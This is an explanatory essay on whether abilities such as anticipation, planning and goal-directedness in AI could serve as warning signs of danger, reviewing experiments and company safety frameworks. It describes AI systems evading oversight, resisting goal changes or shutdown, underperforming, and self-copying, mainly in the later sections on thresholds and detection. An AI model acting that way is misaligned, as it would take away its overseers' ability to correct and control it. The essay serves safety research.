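In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. Its designers gave it no simulator of the game and no planning procedure, but it could do three rounds of internal computation before each move.

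The researchers fitted linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Probes that used the network's activity did far better than probes that used only the board. Together, the predictions formed a map of the route ahead.

These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets over successive rounds of computation, and longer routes replaced some that ran into an obstacle. When the researchers made the player wait for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra rounds, the routes became better predictions of the player's later actions.

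To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short way and a long way to the same place. They added the activity pattern for "never" to squares on the short way, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long way. They counted an intervention as successful if it made the network solve the level by the long way.

| What the intervention redirected | With the probes' patterns | With random patterns |
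|---|---|---|
| The player's route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route, in another 200 levels | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The table gives results for the last of the network's three layers. In the other two layers, the effect on the player was similar and the effect on boxes was weaker. During training, the network began to benefit from extra waiting time at about the time the routes became readable.

This is much stronger evidence of planning than anyone has for a cell. The network represents what its actions will do to the boxes and uses this to choose its moves, which puts it near the "Popperian" level of Dennett's ladder. But the interventions changed the route, not the goal, so they can't show whether the network would leave a box alone if its target became worthless, as the rats stopped pressing the lever once its food had become disgusting. They also don't apply Kenton and colleagues' test of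 agency, because a push always had the same effect.

### Good predictions from the wrong model

Accurate prediction does not guarantee a correct model of the process behind the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

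They then trained the network a little further to give the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's answers. It found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one that depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when they applied it to a system that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

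A second experiment suggests that such networks instead learn the distinctions they need for prediction and lose others. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the moves of the board game Othello, and most of the next moves the networks predicted were legal. When the researchers trained one type of network further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that still had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This fits Wentworth's argument about regulators, in which a system with only one task doesn't need to store more than that task requires.

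Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with planets to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

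The network's model then depended on how many past positions it received. When it received only the last two, a linear probe could read the gravitational force from the network almost perfectly (R² of 0.999). When it received 100, the probe read the force less well (about 0.9) but could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (0.998). The first model resembled Newton's explanation of orbits by forces, and the second resembled Kepler's earlier description of them as ellipses.

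The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise, so prediction scores alone would have favoured the network with the less general model. The difference between the two networks would matter if something knocked a planet off course, because the force law would still apply and the old ellipse would not. The Kai clock resembles the ellipse-fitting network, since it predicts dawn by matching a cycle and contains no model of why the sun rises.

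Neither study tested this. Neither network could act on the planets, so the experiments cover mirroring something outside the network but not predicting the effects of actions. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, which show that a network carries information but not that it uses that information.

### Putting separate facts together

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, included actions in the artificial worlds they built. Each world had 1,024 states and a simple rule, for example that going right always undoes going left. They hid some of the moves during training. A network trained on an example where "left" leads from state 2 to state 1 should be able to infer that "right" leads from 1 to 2.

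Networks trained in the usual way, by predicting each state from the one before, got under 1 percent of these hidden moves right. Networks trained on the same paths without seeing the states in between averaged 96 percent on three of the rules.

This seems to be because a network that must predict where two moves lead, without seeing the state in between, has to work out that state and use it as the start of the second move. This encourages it to represent a state the same way whether it starts or arrives there. What it learns about moves that end in a state can then help it predict moves that start there. Predicting one visible step at a time doesn't require this shared representation. Similarly, Richens and colleagues proved that agents with one-step goals don't need a world model.

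The improvement carried over to action. When reaching a goal efficiently required hidden moves, networks trained with hidden states took the best route 78 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the others. But accuracy fell from 95 percent for moves that took one round of inference to 49 percent for moves that took two. Neither kind of training taught the networks that repeating an action a certain number of times leads back to the start.

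Learning the rule was also fairly sudden. In one world, the networks had fitted all the visible moves after 1,200 training steps, but they reached 50 percent on the hidden ones only after 16,000. Testing only the visible moves would have shown no change during that time.

Detkov and Thomson found a similar effect in language models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, which they trained further on articles about family relationships and similar topics. Models trained on articles that named everyone in a chain of relationships never inferred the missing links, such as that a parent's parent is a grandparent. When the articles left out the person in the middle, the models got 81 percent right.

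### Whether better prediction leads to better action

Some developers now train language models to predict what they will observe after each action, hoping this will make them act better. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested this with a control much like the unrelated lights and shocks in conditioning experiments. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on household tasks described in text. They rewarded one version for predicting the true next observation, a second for predicting an observation from a different moment, and a third by coin flip.

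| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Success on a single attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Wrong observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Learning the wrong observations made the model much worse at prediction, but it still acted almost as well as the model that learned the right ones. Most of the improvement must have come from something in the training other than the correct observations. The trained models may have done better because they got stuck less often. The original model spent about 25 percent of its steps repeating a cycle of actions, while the three trained models in the table spent 2 to 3 percent.

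The models in the table chose from a list of possible actions. When they had to write their own actions, training on wrong observations gave the higher success rate, 14.5 percent against 9.0 percent. The result comes from one small model, and a stronger one might make better use of accurate predictions. Still, it is a good reason not to infer a better world model from better performance, just as a trained cell's stronger response doesn't prove that it has learned an association.

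### Learning an unfamiliar environment

The networks described so far mostly worked in environments like those they had trained on. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI system into unfamiliar games without instructions. The system has to act to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. Those scores are weak evidence of how later models perform.

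To win such a game, a player must learn from consequences within one "lifetime", including what its own actions do. An individual *E. coli* shows no sign of this kind of learning, and its lineages adjust to new consequences only over many generations.

If a later model scored over 70 percent, steady improvement could explain the rise, even though it would look like a threshold. For example, when a game requires ten correct discoveries in a row, a system that gets each one right 60 percent of the time will finish 0.6 percent of games, while one that gets each right 97 percent of the time will finish 74 percent. We also can't tell from a score whether a system won by building a model of the game or by efficient trial and error.

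### How hard a model works towards its goal

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with the score

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, with an error of about 10 percent per measurement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two random blocks make a 15-centimetre tower, and the model builds a 17-centimetre tower but could reach 18 by measuring as carefully as it can. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1, because the score compares its result with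 what it could achieve at its own level of ability.

The researchers also asked each model to estimate the height of one block as a separate task, to measure its ability. All eight models tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores.

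These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. However, the score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers might take fewer measurements because it is pursuing brevity.

Everitt and colleagues also told Gemini 2.0 Flash that "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother", and its performance fell. This resembles the experiment with the rats and the spoiled food, but it is much weaker evidence, because the model could have been following a hint to try less hard.

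Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to separating goals from habits. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move across a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. Of its few mistaken moves, 75 percent were towards the key.

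Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. *E. coli* does something similar when it swims towards MeAsp, a chemical it can't use as food.

A probe fitted to the model's activity recovered a rough map of the grid, with about 70 percent of squares correct. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were good moves on this map. The model may therefore have been pursuing the right goal using an inaccurate map. But changing the activity in a single layer did not affect the model's moves; they changed only when all layers were altered at once. Unlike the routes in the Sokoban network, these maps have not been shown to guide what the model does.

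None of these experiments reproduces the rat experiment. To do that, researchers could train a model on one set of texts in which an action produces a certain item and a separate set in which that item has become harmful. They would then offer the model the action without showing it the result. Putting both facts in the prompt would be a much easier test, because the model would have them side by side. Detkov and Thomson's results suggest that the outcome of the harder test could depend on how the training texts presented the facts.

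## Whether such thresholds could serve as warning signs

Suppose an AI system passed the harder version of the rat experiment, and gave up an action after learning separately that its result had become harmful. Its developers would have good evidence that it acts for the sake of outcomes. For this to be a warning of danger, four things would have to be true:

1. The ability marks a real change in what a system can do.
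2. In AI systems, it appears before dangerous pursuit of goals, or together with it.
3. Developers can detect it in time to act.
4. Current systems don't already have it.

A system pursues goals dangerously when it works towards an outcome that people don't want and finds ways around obstacles, including people's attempts to stop it. The four conditions apply to any other candidate threshold, from anticipation alone to a full world model.

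Even if every dangerous system anticipates, anticipation is a poor warning sign if most harmless systems do too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one system in twenty is dangerous. If all dangerous systems and 90 percent of harmless ones anticipate, finding anticipation in a system raises the probability that it is dangerous from 5 percent to only about 5.5 percent. If 80 percent of dangerous systems but only 10 percent of harmless ones pass a stricter test, a pass raises the probability to about 30 percent.

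Nobody knows the real percentages for any of these abilities. Doctors can check a disease test against patients who turned out to have the disease, but AI researchers have no comparable set of systems known to be dangerous in this sense.

### A chosen mark on a gradual scale

A warning threshold doesn't have to mark a sudden change in ability. Rivers rise gradually, and officials still issue a flood warning when the water passes a mark on a gauge. The first condition can therefore be weakened to require only that a system with more of the ability can do more. This makes the finding that many apparent steps come from the test's pass mark less damaging to the use of thresholds as warnings.

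Officials can choose a sensible flood-warning mark because they know how high the river banks are, but nobody has measured how much planning or goal-directedness makes an AI system dangerous.

Some researchers who see goals as a matter of degree have proposed ways to measure them. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) argues that goals emerge gradually in systems that depend on a constant flow of energy, as these systems gain reliable information about their surroundings and use it to keep themselves going. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* covers simple physical systems, organisms, language models and robots. It proposes intervening in a system to test whether it only appears to have a goal or contains a mechanism that stores information about the goal and keeps it stable.

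A stored goal is a weaker warning sign than a goal the system protects from change. A thermostat stores its goal in the setting of a dial, and if someone turns the dial, it pursues the new temperature and does not restore the old one. A thermostat that turned its dial back would heat the house no better, but its owner would have lost control of it. Because many harmless devices store goals, changing a system's goal to see whether the system restores it is more informative than checking whether it stores one.

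### What carries over from organisms

The second condition is about the order in which these abilities appear, and most of what we know about that order comes from animals. That knowledge helps only if similar pressures shape AI systems.

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar argue in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (2023) that some patterns in biological evolution also apply to AI. In convergent evolution, lineages with different origins evolve similar features. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to swim fast without wasting energy, and water resists them in the same way. Multicellular life evolved at least 11 times, and visual organs possibly hundreds of times. When very different lineages keep arriving at the same solution, the reason may be general enough to apply to machines too.

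A feature can be widespread without being convergent. Many animals have hooves, but they inherited them from a common ancestor, so hooves count as one solution. Convergence also has preconditions. Animals without backbones don't develop the shark's shape even when they face the same conditions. To apply a case of convergence to AI, you have to know what it depended on, which Kulveit and Hadshar admit is often hard to work out.

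Anticipation looks convergent by this standard. *E. coli* links warmth to respiration, cyanobacteria use a protein clock, and laboratory yeast evolved a response to caffeine, and these mechanisms have little in common. But most of the yeast later lost its anticipation, so the trait apparently disappears easily under selection when something simpler works.

Cells benefit from anticipating because a late response slows their growth, whereas a language model anticipates because its training rewards prediction directly. Since these reasons differ, what usually follows anticipation in living things is a poor guide to what follows it in AI.

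Kulveit and Hadshar also discuss agency, in Dennett's sense of behaviour you can predict by assuming a goal. They find it only somewhat convergent. It appears in many animals, but to predict most of them you also need to know a lot about their instincts and habits. Their tentative explanation is that processing information takes a lot of resources, and more coherent agency often doesn't bring enough benefit to justify using them. If they are right, the weak agency of most animals is little reassurance about AI, because developers may be willing to pay for far more computation than an animal can sustain. They also point out that a well-known argument about AI risk, that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and gain power, relies on a claim about convergence whose preconditions may not hold for advanced AI.

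Language provides the clearest evidence against assuming that AI gains abilities in the same order as animals. Dennett's ladder puts language at the top, above learning from consequences and trying out actions in the imagination. Language models acquired language first, and models that wrote fluently still failed almost completely at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Even if later models do well at such games, AI will have gained these abilities in a different order from animals. The second condition therefore needs evidence from AI systems themselves, and nobody has tracked these abilities through a series of systems to see which came before dangerous behaviour.

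### Goals that designers supply

Some theorists think the comparison fails for a deeper reason, which is that organisms have goals because they must keep themselves going, whereas machines only have objectives that people gave them. Jaeger and colleagues (2024) take this position in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization*, and Barandiaran and Rama likewise ground goals in self-maintenance. Similarly, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that speculation about superintelligence needs both technical knowledge of machine learning and what biologists and psychologists have learned about what it means for a system to have goals or interests.

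Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, turn the objection into a set of conditions and test it on the warmed *E. coli*. A system has agency, they propose, if it meets all three:

- It compresses the details of its own state into a few summary variables. For the bacterium, temperature stands in for a whole set of conditions.
- Those variables then constrain what its parts do, as warmth leads the cell to turn down its respiration genes.
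- The system generates these constraints itself, instead of getting them from a designer.

A Watt governor, which uses spinning arms to control an engine's steam valve, meets only the second condition. Its arms constrain the valve, but nothing in it compresses information. A language model meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because its developers chose the objective that shaped it, and further training on human ratings fits its behaviour more closely to what other people want. The bacterium meets all three, so Horibe and Suzuki count it as a minimal agent and the language model as a sophisticated regulator.

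Part of their evidence for the bacterium is that *E. coli* weakened this link when experimenters reversed the order of events. But the link changed over generations, not within any single cell, and in an environment the experimenters had designed. If this counts as the bacterium reorganising itself, it is hard to see why retraining a network should not. The remaining difference is that evolution selects for survival, while retraining selects for a designer's objective.

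That difference does not separate living things from computers as neatly as the objection requires. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes simulations at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which artificial agents developed intelligent behaviour without explicit goals or rewards, although programmers wrote the rules of the simulated worlds. One world had about a million grid cells and 10,000 agents. Rich sensory input and a large, stable environment were important to the result.

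The origin of a goal matters less for a warning sign than these theorists' question suggests. A homing torpedo got its goal from its designers and gains nothing from hitting a ship, but it can still sink the ship. The objection from self-maintenance is a good reason not to assume that an AI system will want to survive merely because organisms do, but it doesn't show that a goal supplied by people is safe.

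### Danger without crossing the line

A warning sign can also fail because the harm arrives without it. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, accepts that life-like agency is different from anything in current AI. But he argues that the nearer danger is a machine that takes energy from its environment, maintains itself and reproduces, even if it is not intelligent. Bacteria had this kind of agency long before anything could think, and Hossaini writes that they kill more people than smart bombs do.

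Hossaini supports this with examples of simple systems that do more than expected. In 1998, researchers reported that a crude robot with a simple neural network had learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, and that its limited vision and movement had made the problem easier. Hossaini argues that if such a machine could also build its own replacements, it could spread like an invasive species. He recommends engineering standards that stop machines from harvesting energy directly, audits of energy use to find unexpected agency in computer networks, and containment methods borrowed from epidemiology.

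The general point is persuasive, since a self-copying machine could do great damage while only reacting to its surroundings, and tests for planning or for knowledge of outcomes would miss it. His proposed marker is less convincing. He says that viruses, unlike bacteria, are not alive because they cannot process energy, but he lists smallpox, a virus, among the invaders that cause harm without intelligence. Smallpox spreads by using the energy and machinery of the cells it infects. A computer program could similarly copy itself onto other people's machines and run on their electricity. A ban on harvesting energy would not affect it, and an audit might not distinguish it from other software.

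Self-reproduction therefore needs its own tests. None of the thresholds for anticipation, learning or goal-directedness would reliably reveal it.

### Detection and the gaming problem

Researchers can look for an ability in what a system does or in what happens inside it. Behaviour is easier to observe, but training on human text can make it less reliable as evidence. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the *gaming problem*, which they raised about sentience, the capacity to have feelings. A crab that tends a wound has never read a description of pain, so its behaviour is some evidence that the wound hurts. A language model has learned from enormous numbers of such descriptions and can produce words and choices that suggest pain whether or not it feels anything, so its behaviour is much weaker evidence.

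In the earlier example, 80 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of harmless ones passed the stricter test. If imitation raises the share of harmless systems that pass to 70 percent, the probability that a passing system is dangerous falls from about 30 percent to about 6 percent, barely higher than before the test.

The same problem affects tests of goals. Human writing often describes people who stop wanting food once they learn it has gone bad, so a language model that refuses a spoiled item may be reproducing that pattern rather than working out what its action would lead to. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes these models as "high-capacity simulators of discourse and task performance" and recommends using words like "belief" and "desire" only for carefully specified functions.

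Whether a model is only imitating matters less for judging danger than for judging feelings. Imitated pain may not hurt anyone, but a model that imitates a saboteur can delete a company's files if it has access to them. The main difficulty is predicting what the model will do outside the test, because a model that passed when the situation resembled a familiar story may behave quite differently when no story fits. Researchers can reduce this problem by using invented items and actions, and by checking that the model stops acting that way when the same facts no longer give it a reason to. A model may also behave differently in a test than in normal use if it recognises the test.

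Arghal and colleagues point out that consistent failure on a test may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal. The difference matters for safety because a system that has a harmful goal but lacks ability could become dangerous without any change in its goal. To tell these apart, the researchers first ran standard capability tests, then changed the environment in ways that kept the task equally difficult.

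Looking inside the system avoids some of these problems. Methods that change a network's activity, like those used on the Sokoban network, can show that a plan controls its moves, however good the network is at imitation. But they are not yet dependable enough to be the main source of warning. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that the company already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Finding goals is harder still. Project Telos, a group of researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and philosophy, concludes that no robust method yet exists for detecting which goals an AI system is pursuing.

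Detection also has to come early enough to leave time for a response, whether that is a bacterium making new enzymes or developers building safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new models gain 4 points a month on some test, that developers run the test every three months, and that safeguards take two months to build. Models could gain 12 points between tests and another 8 before the safeguards are ready, so the warning threshold has to be at least 20 points below the dangerous level. If models improved twice as fast, the margin would have to be at least 40 points.

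A safety margin does not help if the ability appears suddenly, as the ability to infer hidden moves did in one of Detkov and Thomson's worlds. Frequent tests of the ability itself, on versions saved during training, would have detected it.

### Lines that current systems have crossed

Some of the candidates fail the fourth condition outright. Every language model anticipates from the start of its training. The Sokoban network, a harmless puzzle-solver, has plans that control what it does. Companies already sell AI agents that carry out tasks with many steps. A warning based on any of these would have been triggered years ago.

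An ability such as planning can be necessary for danger without being sufficient. Its presence would then make danger possible but wouldn't show when it will arise. A system has a reason to gain resources or avoid being switched off only if its goal extends far enough for these things to help, and it must also recognise that reason and act on it. The Sokoban network's goal ends when the last box is in place.

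For more demanding abilities, the answer is mostly unknown. Nobody has reported the full rat experiment on a language model, so if a model passed it tomorrow, we would not know whether the ability was new or several years old. Developers could find out by giving the same test to older models they still have. If the older models fail, the ability is recent. If they also pass, it has probably coexisted with ordinary, useful behaviour for some time and is a weak sign of danger.

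### The thresholds that companies use

AI companies already have warning thresholds, defined mostly by what a model could do rather than by what kind of thing it is. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two kinds. *Critical* capability levels mark the point where a model without safeguards could increase the risk of severe harm. *Tracked* levels, new in this version, mark a lower point where significant but less severe harm becomes possible.

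The threshold closest to goal-directedness is a tracked level called "stealth and situational awareness", which concerns instrumental reasoning, or reasoning about means to an end. A model reaches this level when such reasoning makes it good enough at finding and using relevant details of its setting, and at getting around basic oversight, that without extra safeguards "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

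This definition avoids the dispute about where goals begin. A model can reach the level without having any harmful goal, because the level depends only on what the model could do if it had one. When Google DeepMind later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can accept the risk if the safeguards are adequate or if the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. Judging the model's inclinations brings back the problem of detecting goals.

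The timing for tracked levels is also less cautious than it might be. For critical levels, Google DeepMind sets *alert thresholds* slightly earlier, in case a model reaches the level before the next full assessment. The framework describes no alert thresholds for tracked levels, though the company uses early-warning tests to judge how close a model is to them. The company also acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective judgement. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

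The framework has separate critical levels for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the lower level when its use has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. In the terms used for cells, this is a reactive trigger, and the alert threshold is meant to make up for the delay. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it.

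Anthropic's equivalent threshold can be met before a speed-up happens, because it applies if the company either observes a large speed-up or expects one. The threshold is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

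Acting on an expectation has the same advantages and risks for the company as for a bacterium. The company gains time to prepare, but it will sometimes prepare for a speed-up that doesn't come. The cost-benefit condition suggests that this is worthwhile if being late does much more harm than a false alarm. Whether it is worthwhile also depends on how good the forecast is, and a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result.

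### Candidate signs, from weak to strong

The ranking below is the author's inference from the evidence on organisms and AI systems. Nobody has tested the ranking against systems known to be dangerous. A sign ranks higher if fewer harmless systems are likely to show it.

| Sign | Likely false alarms | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bare anticipation | Every language model; timers and clocks | Harmful programs that only react, such as one that copies itself whenever it finds an unprotected computer |
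| A readable model of the environment inside the network | Networks that predict but can't act; models that a network contains but doesn't use | A model stored in a form that the researchers' tools can't read |
| Plans that control behaviour | Puzzle-solvers and route-finders | Planning spread across written notes or several systems |
| Behaviour that changes when only the outcome changes | Assistants that adjust to what a user wants; imitation of how people react | Harmful habits that persist after the outcome loses its value; systems that know both facts but fail to combine them |
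| Costly preparation for an event never met in training | Useful foresight, such as backing up files; events that resemble something in the training text | Danger in familiar situations |

Changing only the value of an outcome is a stronger test of goal-directedness than looking for a plan, because it tests what the plan is for. If a system abandons its plan when the result becomes worthless, it was following the plan to get that result. A good assistant should also do this, so passing the test is little evidence of danger until researchers know which outcomes the system pursues. They could vary many outcomes, including some that its users are indifferent to, and see which ones change its behaviour.

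Preparation for a new event ranks highest because neither past reward nor habit can easily explain it. The system has to predict what is coming and identify what would help. As in Mitchell's tests for cells, the preparation should put the system at a disadvantage at the time and follow only the right cue, since otherwise a system that always takes precautions would pass. The event must also be truly unfamiliar. Shutdown would be a poor choice because a model could copy the many machines in human fiction that resist being switched off.

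Two signs together are more informative than one if they are independent. With the invented numbers used earlier, passing the stricter test raised the probability of danger from 5 percent to about 30 percent. If dangerous systems were also four times as likely as harmless ones to pass a second, unrelated test, passing both would raise it to about 63 percent. The top two signs in the table probably overlap, since both require a system to combine facts that it learned separately. A harmless but generally capable model might pass both, so passing the second would add much less evidence of danger.

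Researchers could look for a more specific sign by letting a system infer from separate facts that its developers are about to change its goal, then seeing whether it gives something up to keep the old one. Few harmless systems should do this. However, a system that did it outside an experiment would already be resisting human control. To get an earlier warning, researchers would have to test the system while it is still too weak for its resistance to succeed.
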